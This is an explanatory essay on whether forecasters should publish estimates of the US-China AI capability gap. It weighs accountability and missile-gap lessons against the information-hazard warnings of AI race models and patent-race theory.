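# Whether forecasters and evaluators should publish estimates of relative AI standing

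## What an estimate of relative AI standing is, and why publishing one is disputed

In spring 2026, two respected publishers described the gap between American and Chinese AI models differently. In April, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) reported in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best US model 2.7% ahead. On May 1, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the most capable Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the leading American models.

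An estimate of relative AI standing is a number for how far one AI developer or country is ahead of or behind another. Supporters of publishing these estimates think they correct false beliefs and help governments plan. Critics worry about how rivals will react to them.

### Three forms of estimate

The simplest estimate of relative AI standing is a rank. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it soon ranked third in the world for "model intelligence", according to the Associated Press in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026). A rank doesn't show the size of the gap, so third place can mean slightly behind the leader or a year behind.

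A score gap shows how far apart two models are on one scale, such as the share of test questions each answers correctly, or the chess-style rating that Stanford HAI took from Arena, a website where people vote on which model did better. But few readers can tell whether a gap of 39 rating points is large.

The third form, months behind, is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching the same level. An evaluator tests the follower's newest model, looks for an earlier model from the leader that performed about as well, and counts the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for hacking skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and got different estimates for the same model on different tasks. On short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about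 as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On long simulated attacks, its nearest match was Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier in November 2025.

A lag in time and a gap in capability do not always change together. The research group Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. That implies the leaders are gaining roughly two points a month. If they sped up to four points a month and the downloadable models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would shrink to two months.

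Published estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China vary widely. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from the Asia Society, puts it at roughly two to three months. Chris McGuire, interviewed in July 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, said six to eight months. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might reach nine months. Part of this spread reflects legitimate differences in dates, tests and choice of models, which headlines mostly leave out.

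### Who publishes the figures, and who reads them

Universities, research groups, think tanks and government institutes publish estimates, and so do AI companies about themselves. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the institute to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition.

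Published estimates reach many readers besides the American policymakers a publisher may have in mind. Most of the public sees the figures in the news. Buyers use them to choose products. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), thinks that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 or 2% is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. Governments read the estimates when deciding on export controls or cyber defence. Competitors read them too. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business outlet, ran the Stanford finding under a headline about "near parity". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

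### What outsiders can and cannot measure

The frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Nearly every published estimate covers only the public frontier, which counts released models. Companies also have internal models, which they have trained and may be using but have not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public and official knowledge of such systems as particularly limited. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this limit in an economic model of AI races, in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. An estimated gap of eight months between released models may therefore overstate or understate the gap between the laboratories that made them.

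Open-weight models and distillation also affect what a gap means. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards, so the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones is also roughly the time before a dangerous ability becomes available without controls. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. McGuire describes Chinese companies sending American models hundreds of thousands or even millions of queries for this purpose. DW reports that Beijing rejects the accusation as baseless.

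If distillation matters as much as McGuire thinks, the follower's position depends partly on the leader's. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want an estimate of what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A lag measured while both sides run at full speed does not provide that estimate, because a slower leader would leave its followers less to copy.

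### The case for publishing

One argument for publishing estimates is accountability. Developers choose which test results to advertise, and outsiders can check that choice. In DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model appeared much closer to parity than it did in CAISI's evaluation, which used tests fixed in advance. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) similarly presents publishing test evidence as a way to cut through hype and give government, industry and researchers a shared basis for argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says public disclosure is much more likely to produce accountability because journalists, academics and civil society can then take part. It also acknowledges that transparency alone guarantees nothing and can conflict with security and trade secrets.

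Publication can also correct a false belief before someone acts on it. The standard historical case is the "missile gap", the American fear around 1960 that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead in intercontinental missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), a 1961 intelligence estimate put the totals at four Soviet missiles and about forty American ones. Officials kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years, and the United States rushed to build missiles to close a gap that did not exist. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who study technology races mathematically, see the same danger in AI, where a developer that wrongly thinks it is behind may start a race that accurate public figures would have prevented.

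Another reason to publish estimates is to improve decisions in general. AISI treats the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time for cyber defenders, who can use the strongest closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equivalent tools. Defenders will plan badly if they believe they have ten months when they have four.

Relative standing also tends to become known even when no one publishes estimates. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither government, nor the companies under it, has much incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so the truth tends to come out in shocks. Its example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which revealed a far narrower gap than observers had assumed. Regular estimates might at least make such surprises smaller.

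### Two warnings

The case against publication starts from the idea of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Better measurement can address the harm from inaccurate estimates, but critics of publication think accurate estimates can also cause harm, which better measurement would not prevent.

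The first warning against publishing concerns near-parity, a gap so small that either side could plausibly take the lead soon. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to gain speed by skimping on safety. It looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Teams might get there gradually, with one trimming its precautions a little, another responding, and so on until no team gains from further cuts. By then the precautions may be very thin, though every team would have preferred that all of them stay careful. The pressure to trim is strongest when teams can see that they are close together. The paper's conclusion about information on capabilities in general is that "we'd be better off not knowing".

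The second warning is that when the gap is large, a competitor that learns it is behind may respond with a catch-up push, meaning extra effort, spending or risk-taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, compares the situation to a foot race in which runners far behind give up, while those slightly less far behind can still win, but only by cutting corners. Officials may reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that they would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative was lagging behind a rival.

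The warnings cover both small and large gaps, so a critic who accepted them all without conditions could object to any estimate. But the sources of these warnings attach conditions, and the conditions conflict. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a closer race with full information is more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable laggard that is bitterly hostile to the leader becomes less dangerous once it catches up, so news of a narrowing gap could be good news. Emery-Xu and colleagues find public knowledge of capabilities worse than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. The disagreement is over which of these conditions hold in the AI industry.

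Both warnings also assume that a competitor learns something from publication. This is doubtful for released models, because a laboratory that can query a rival's model can also test it, and can probably judge its own standing better than it could from any index. The assumption is more plausible for internal models, which a competitor cannot test. Even for released models, publication could create what Bostrom's catalogue calls an attention hazard, in which harm comes from making a known fact more prominent, because the ministers who fund a catch-up push are more likely to read headlines than to run benchmarks.

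### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a government is deciding whether to impose a safety delay on its AI companies. If its country leads by eight months, the delay is worth 10, because there is time for safety work and the country keeps its lead. If the lead is only two months, the delay is worth −20, because a less careful rival takes over. Imposing no delay is worth 0. The government thinks the two leads are equally likely.

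| Policy | Lead is eight months | Lead is two months | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always delay | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Delay only if the lead is eight months | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Without information, the government does not delay and gets 0. With a perfect estimate, it can follow the last row and get 5. The difference of 5 is the value of the information, which is the most the government should give up to have it.

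If the rival also reads the estimate and responds with a push that causes the first country an average loss of 7, the country's total falls to −2, and it would have been better off with no estimate. The same is true for any average loss above 5. If the evaluators tell only the government, the country keeps the full 5, at least until the rival notices the delay and works out the reason.

The value of a report also depends on its accuracy. Suppose the evaluators report the correct gap with probability *q*, whichever gap it is. After a report of eight months, a delay is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 30*q* − 20, which is positive only when *q* is above two thirds. At 80% accuracy the report is worth 2 instead of 5, since the government receives an eight-month report half the time and then expects to gain 4 from a delay. The rival may react just as strongly to an unreliable estimate as to a reliable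 one, so a poor estimate can lose most of its benefit and still do all of its harm. This is a practical worry because respected publishers' estimates were far apart in spring 2026.

### The choices open to a publisher

A publisher can release an estimate in full, withhold it, delay it, make it less precise, or share it with only some readers. Bostrom, despite his attention to hazards, thinks that in many cases the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist, and that when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to provide more. A bare "2.7%" is a reasonable candidate for adding information. Withholding can extend to not measuring at all, which avoids leaks but leaves the government in the example at 0.

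Delayed publication suits information that loses strategic value faster than it loses public value. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies give some details of internal models to auditors and regulators first, and to the public after a short delay. AISI's work followed a similar sequence. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from 2025, and released its first public analysis in July 2026.

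Blurring means giving a range or a summary instead of an exact figure. The same proposal would let companies protect details of their computing resources by publishing only high-level summaries. How much useful information a reader loses depends on the decision they are making. A government that only needs to know whether its lead exceeds six months can use "between seven and ten months" as well as "eight months".

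Sharing an estimate with only some readers looks best in the invented example, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for a version of this with real governments, in which AI capabilities must be reported to officials. But limiting access gives up much of the accountability that publication was meant to provide. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. The missile gap is also a difficult case for limited sharing. By 1961 American intelligence had the correct figure for Soviet missiles, but the people who could have used it to argue against the build-up did not have it.

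## "Racing to the Precipice" and its revision: when knowing a rival's capability raises the danger

The warning about near-parity comes from a short model in which Armstrong and colleagues compared how carefully teams would build AI if they knew nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Teams were safest when they knew nobody's capability, not even their own. Ten years later, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the leading team always wins, so their objection to openness covers only highly decisive races.

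### The original model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because they never finish their AIs.

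A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. If *µ* is 0.5, a team with no skill that takes no precautions beats a team with maximum skill that takes every precaution. If *µ* is 10, one point rarely changes the order.

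### What the teams do with what they know

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is *εes*/*µ*. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

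If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams take more care than weak ones. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team of capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/2. If the rival follows this rule, its score is half its capability, so the first team's chance of winning is proportional to its own score, *x* − *s*. A win is worth *s*, so the team maximizes *s*(*x* − *s*), which peaks at *s* = *x*/2. A weak team takes more risk because it can't win otherwise.

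When everyone's capability is public, the leader can calculate how much care it can take and still win. Suppose its lead, *Δ*, is 0.1, and *e* is still 1, so that losing is worth nothing. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the second team can overtake by dropping its own safety to just below 0.2, because an almost 20% chance of success is better than nothing. So the leader has to lower its safety to 0.1. The second team could then overtake only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. A known lead of 0.1 therefore means a 90% risk of disaster. With a known lead of 0.8, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, and the risk is 20%.

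Lower enmity helps the leader because the second team then has something to lose by overtaking recklessly. Overtaking gives the second team at most *s* − *Δ*, while staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader's safety level is *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where these two payoffs are equal.

The table gives the general formulas. They hold as long as no team reaches full safety.

| Teams know | Safety level | Disaster risk |
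|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) |
| Their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* for the leader | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

The risks for two teams are as follows (when *µ* exceeds *e*, the figure for public information needs a correction for leaders that have reached full safety).

| Teams know | *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
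|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in all three columns. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge in one column, less safe in another, and equally safe in the remaining one, for reasons that matter to anyone thinking of publishing.

With *e* = 1 and a leader with capability 1, the leader's safety level is 0.5 if capabilities are private, so the risk is 50% whatever the rival's capability. If capabilities are published, the risk rises to 90% when the rival is at 0.9 and falls to 20% when the rival is at 0.2. In general, with these settings, publication makes the race safer when the rival has less than half the leader's capability and more dangerous when it has more than half. At *µ* = 1 the increases and reductions in risk balance exactly, which is why both averages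 are 67%. At *µ* = 2 some gaps are larger than 1, but the leader can't be more than totally safe, which limits the reductions in risk but not the increases.

Lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 reverses the result, making public information safer than private until *µ* reaches about 1.7. Under public information, halving *e* doubles the safety level a leader can maintain at any given gap. Under private information, it raises safety by only a third, from *x*/2 to *x*/1.5. More generally, the formulas make public information safer whenever *e* is below 1 and *µ* is no larger than *e*, and the advantage lasts somewhat beyond that point.

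Even the original model, which critics of publication cite, does not always favour secrecy over openness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest encouraging teams to share more where capability matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams does not give a clear answer either. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is 60% with no information and 67% with either private or public information.

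### The comparison a publisher faces

The paper's strongest result is that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and no publisher can bring that about. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of ignorance in 2013 by arguing that people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there, so they effectively did not know their own ability to build it. That was a fair description of the field at the time. A company that now trains a new model every few months and tests it before release knows a good deal about its own capability, even if the end point is still unclear, and withholding an index would not change that.

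That leaves a choice between private and public knowledge. Rivals can test each other's released models, so an estimate based on those models moves them only part of the way from private to public knowledge.

The averages in the table assume that teams either always learn the gap or never do. A publisher could instead decide after measuring the gap, and might prefer to release the result only when the gap is large and therefore reassuring. But readers who understood this policy would infer from silence that the race was close, which is what the publisher wanted to hide.

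Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a related problem in which a laboratory has proof that a capability is dangerous and chooses whether to reveal it. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but it also hints that the laboratory is ahead. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often, and a sensible rival allows for this when it reads a warning. If a government pays for warnings, laboratories issue more of them and each is more likely to make the rival accelerate, even though the rival's belief about how advanced the sender is stays the same. The result depends on the lead being small enough to contest, because news of progress would discourage a rival that had no hope of catching up. Ding's setting is narrower than a public index, since the laboratory reveals a hazard and not its rank, but it shows that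 the choice to publish can itself carry information.

### What changes when the leader can lose

In the original model, the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, compares this to a cliff. If two teams are almost level, the one behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting safety slightly. The extra risk is also tiny, so the cut is always worth making, and the other team then does the same. Most of the danger in a close race comes from this jump, but real research is seldom so predictable. The lagging team might have better luck with an experiment, or the leader might miss something. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of graphite in a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum. Soviet scientists had found that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor but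 failed to apply the finding, and Enrico Fermi was the first to use it.

Their revision turns the cliff into a slope. Two states compete, and each one's performance is still its capability minus its safety level. If the performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)])

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. For a performance lead of 0.2, the formula gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader wins for certain and the original model returns as a special case.

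The benefit of cutting safety depends heavily on *m*. Suppose two states have the same performance and one cuts its safety by 0.1. At *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5%, which is hardly worth an extra ten percentage points of disaster risk. At *m* = 20, the chance rises to 88%.

In the model with public information and *e* = 1, two rivals with exactly equal capability each choose a safety level of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less. If their capabilities differ, the solution has to be found by numerical search.

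| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Disaster risk, capabilities level | Disaster risk, capability gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 9% |
| 6 | 77% | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 32% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 20% |

News of a close race is harmless in the table's top rows but very dangerous in the bottom ones. At *m* = 2, the level race is the safer of the two, because only a state that knows it is well behind has a reason to cut corners. The table therefore shows that a small gap is not dangerous in itself.

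When capability is private information, the risk comes from a state that knows it is weak but doesn't know how its rival is doing, so it gambles in case the rival is only slightly ahead. As decisiveness falls, rivals who can see that they are close soon stop cutting corners, because doing so now adds little to their chance of winning. States that can't see each other's capability change more slowly. The typical gap between them is wider, so a modest drop in decisiveness barely changes who is likely to win, and weak states keep gambling. The weak, careless state also wins more often as luck plays a larger part. Below some level of decisiveness, private information therefore becomes more dangerous than public information.

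In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *e* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and less risky when it is below 6. At *m* = 6, a competitor whose performance lead equals about a seventh of the range of capability wins 77% of the time.

Even in highly decisive races, openness can add little risk. With the same values of *e* and *µ*, the original formulas, which describe the limit in which the leader always wins, give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information. Openness adds more risk when enmity is at its maximum and skill matters more, as in the earlier case of 42% against 33%.

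### When the loser can cause a disaster too

In the original model, the loser's precautions have no effect on safety. This assumption suits a single final test, but AI companies run powerful systems long before anyone wins, and the company in second place can have an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's, with weights *γ* and 1 − *γ*. At *γ* = 1 only the winner's safety counts, and at *γ* = 0.5 both count equally.

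Shared responsibility makes states less careful overall. Weak states become more careful, because their precautions now count even if they lose. But this is outweighed by a weaker incentive for caution, since each state bears all the lost speed from its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to its rival. Countries have the same problem with cutting carbon emissions. With no information, *e* = *µ* = 1 and a leader that always wins, moving from *γ* = 1 to *γ* = 0.5 halves the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%.

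The risk rises under both private and public information, so this change does not by itself favour publishing or withholding. But it does affect what would be worth publishing. If an accident at any company can harm everyone, readers can learn little about total risk from the gap between the top two companies without some indication of how careful each one is.

### Historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their predictions with four historical cases. The race behind the missile gap is their example of a large gap in capability and private information. Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The space race is their example of a small gap and public information. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October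 1957, and the first American satellite followed about four months later. For a small gap and private information, they use South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which built six weapons without setting off a race. For a large gap and public information, they use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of whose members know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

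Each combination has only one case, so these cases are illustrations rather than a test, and some fit loosely. The missile race involved false information more than private information, since the Soviet leadership advertised a lead it did not have. Describing South Africa as close behind a capable leader is odd, because the leaders were the two superpowers. Treaty members also have reasons to stay out of a nuclear race that are unrelated to published stockpiles, such as the threat of sanctions.

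The atomic bomb is more instructive, because decisiveness seems to have changed during that race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test even though Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, a disclosure policy that is safe early could become dangerous as the goal gets closer, so a publisher would have to revisit it.

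### How decisive is the AI race?

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The model's capability scale has no units, so a publisher can't tell which side of the switch a gap of eight months, or 2.7%, falls on.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low for a new and poorly understood technology and high for an improvement on an existing one. In 2023 they suspected that excitement about large language models was hype, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Their case for openness has probably weakened since then, because companies now improve the same kind of model every few months, with fairly predictable returns to computing power. AI development now looks more like the late stage of the bomb project than the early stage.

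*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a contest of the same logistic form but measures leads in months, which makes it easier to compare with published estimates. In its baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, in a race between two laboratories, an eight-month lead gives a 65% chance of winning and a two-month lead gives 54%. Published estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from roughly two to eight months, which in this model changes the leader's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points.

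Gan did not estimate decisiveness from data, so these odds are not evidence that the race is mild. He chose the value that would make three competing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and that share was itself an assumption. His calculation does show how sensitive the result is to decisiveness. Halving it lowers the probability of catastrophe in his model from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the probability to 81%. The laboratories in the model are identical and know it, so the model can't show whether telling them their positions would help.

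The size of the prize also matters. In both Armstrong's model and its revision, one side wins something of known value, and the others get less the more enmity there is between the sides. Gan gives the winner only half of the industry's final value and divides the rest among all the laboratories. Others doubt the race model altogether. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition between the United States and China isn't a race and isn't worth running as one. A 2026 post on the AI Impacts blog argues similarly that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. It imagines chess champions who really are playing hard at chess, but have misread what would benefit them because all the prizes at the event are for checkers.

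If that is right, the models overstate the reward for cutting corners. But developers act on what they believe the prize is. A company that believes, even wrongly, that second place is worthless will respond to a published gap as though *e* were close to 1. Estimates of relative standing may encourage that belief, since describing a developer as months behind suggests that all developers are heading for the same finishing line.

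### Exact gaps and single choices

The rule *s* = *Δ*/*e* requires the leader to know *Δ* exactly. Real estimates are far less precise, and the groups that publish them use different tests. Armstrong and colleagues mention fuzzy information as a possible refinement but leave it out. The 2018 post *AI development incentive gradients* suggests that uncertainty about a rival's capability has a similar effect to uncertainty about who will win. A team that doesn't know exactly how far ahead its rival is can't be confident that a small cut in safety will put it ahead. So an imprecise estimate probably does less harm than an exact one when the race is close, but it also gives a leader with a large gap less assurance that it can be careful and still win.

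Both models also let each side choose only once. Real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and change course. In models of repeated play, this can make transparency helpful, because restraint is easier to sustain when others can see it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a counterexample to the near-parity warning. Its two firms adjust their speed continuously, and when they are level, both can pause if their capabilities are not too far beyond what safety research can handle.

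Armstrong and colleagues noted in 2013 that keeping capabilities secret could damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends their model by letting companies pledge in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI, so a company that loses the race gives up less. In this version, making everyone's capabilities public often increases the incentive to join the pledge, which supports the concern about secrecy. Information that would make a close race more dangerous in the original model can therefore make it easier to agree to share the profits.

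*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence first and making it safe. Its main results concern the number of competitors and their resources. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

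In the model, a firm that can convince its rivals it will move cautiously should lead them to slow down too. To be convinced, rivals need evidence of how the firm is dividing its resources, which published capability estimates don't provide. A company could be eight months ahead because it is reckless or because it is good at its job. Gan is less hopeful about how rivals will respond. In his baseline, a small amount of restraint by one laboratory doesn't change its rivals' speed, and larger restraint slows them only part of the way. Whether they respond at all depends on how large the prize is compared with what every laboratory keeps.

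Because these results change a lot with their assumptions, the models are more useful for identifying what a publisher should find out than for deciding whether to publish. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. Their main evidence from the industry was that leading laboratories published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong's model predicts. This evidence is weak because nobody knows how much more those laboratories would have spent on safety if they had known less about one another's capabilities.

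## How the side that is behind responds: patent-race theory and a behavioural experiment

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses only how careful to be. Real developers also choose how hard to work, and a published gap may affect that too. A company that learns it is eight months behind might spend more to catch up, or conclude that it has lost and put its money elsewhere. Economists have studied this decision since around 1980 in models of patent races, where firms pay for research and only the first to finish gets the patent.

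### Why a firm that is clearly behind eases off

The classic patent-race models predict that a firm will do less research once it is clearly behind, which economists call the discouragement effect. Research costs money now and pays off only if the firm wins, so when a rival gets closer to the patent, the same spending gives the firm that is behind a smaller chance of winning.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out altogether. This result depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would with no competitor, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

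Fudenberg and his co-authors treated a firm as behind if it had the longer expected time left until discovery. A published estimate of months behind is based on past releases instead. A follower with a promising new method could be eight months behind on an index and still expect to make the next discovery first.

The follower has a better chance of catching up when research depends partly on luck. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added uncertainty about research progress. In their main model, the leader still works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a race with two firms and two stages.

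Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, uses a version of that two-stage race that can be solved with a few equations. Each firm needs two breakthroughs to win. Its effort, *e*, is the rate at which it makes breakthroughs, and costs *e*²/2 per unit of time. A firm's best effort equals the value of its position after its next breakthrough minus the value of its position now. If the patent is worth 1 and the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1, the equations give the following efforts.

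| Breakthroughs so far | Effort of firm A | Effort of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has one | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Only A has one | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Both firms have one | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When A makes the first breakthrough, B cuts its effort from 0.35 to 0.25. If B then catches up, its effort nearly triples and A's rises by about half. In this model, news of a gap leads the follower to reduce its effort, while news that the follower has drawn level leads both firms to increase theirs. But the follower's cut does little to slow the race as a whole. Total effort is about 0.70 at the start and 0.72 when A leads, because the leader's increase offsets the follower's cut.

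Secrecy does not remove the discouragement effect either. If neither firm can see the other's progress, a firm without a breakthrough becomes increasingly convinced that its rival has made one, and gradually reduces its effort. A firm with a breakthrough works harder over time because it increasingly suspects that its rival has made one too.

Laboratory evidence for these predictions is weak. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. Tied competitors invested more nearer the end, but investment mostly did not vary with the gap in the way the model predicts. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Followers seem to have kept competing longer than the theory predicts.

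### News that makes catching up worthwhile

In a simple patent race, a rival's success changes only the chance of finishing first. In practice, it may also make a quick response more valuable, as Ding assumes in his model. In his numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to a laboratory if its rival has reached an important milestone, and nothing otherwise. Speeding up costs 3.6 on average. The laboratory initially puts the chance that its rival has reached the milestone at 22%, so it expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up and keeps to its plan. If it learned for certain that its rival had reached the milestone, it would gain at least 4 by speeding up.

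Against an insurmountable lead the discouragement effect returns, so the two predictions differ mainly in what they assume about how contestable the lead is.

Ding also cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is one anecdote, and OpenAI may have responded because the rumour suggested that the problem could be solved. Kocourek acknowledges that revealing a breakthrough can show rivals that a solution exists, but leaves this effect out of his model. An estimate of how many months one side is behind probably reveals less about what can be solved than the announcement of a specific result does.

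Leads in AI currently look contestable. No patent shuts out the developer that comes second, and distillation and open-weight models help it catch up. Kocourek mentions work by Johannes Hörner on races without a finishing line, in which a firm earns money for as long as it is ahead. Competition in those races is not always fiercest when the firms are closest. Such races arguably describe AI companies better than a race for a single patent does, although a developer that expects one decisive breakthrough would disagree.

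Before revealing a breakthrough, a firm has to guess how its rival will respond. In Kocourek's model, revealing a first breakthrough discourages a rival that has not made one but encourages a rival that has. Revealing also puts the firm at a disadvantage, because the rival then knows its relative position and will never reveal its own success in return. The choice depends on the difficulty of the research, which Kocourek measures by combining the cost of effort, the discount rate and the value of the patent. Below a difficulty of about 0.11, firms never reveal a breakthrough, because each expects its rival to catch up soon. Above about 0.17, the first firm to succeed reveals its breakthrough immediately. Between these values, firms reveal only some of the time. The firms in the table face a difficulty of 0.1, so they would not reveal a breakthrough.

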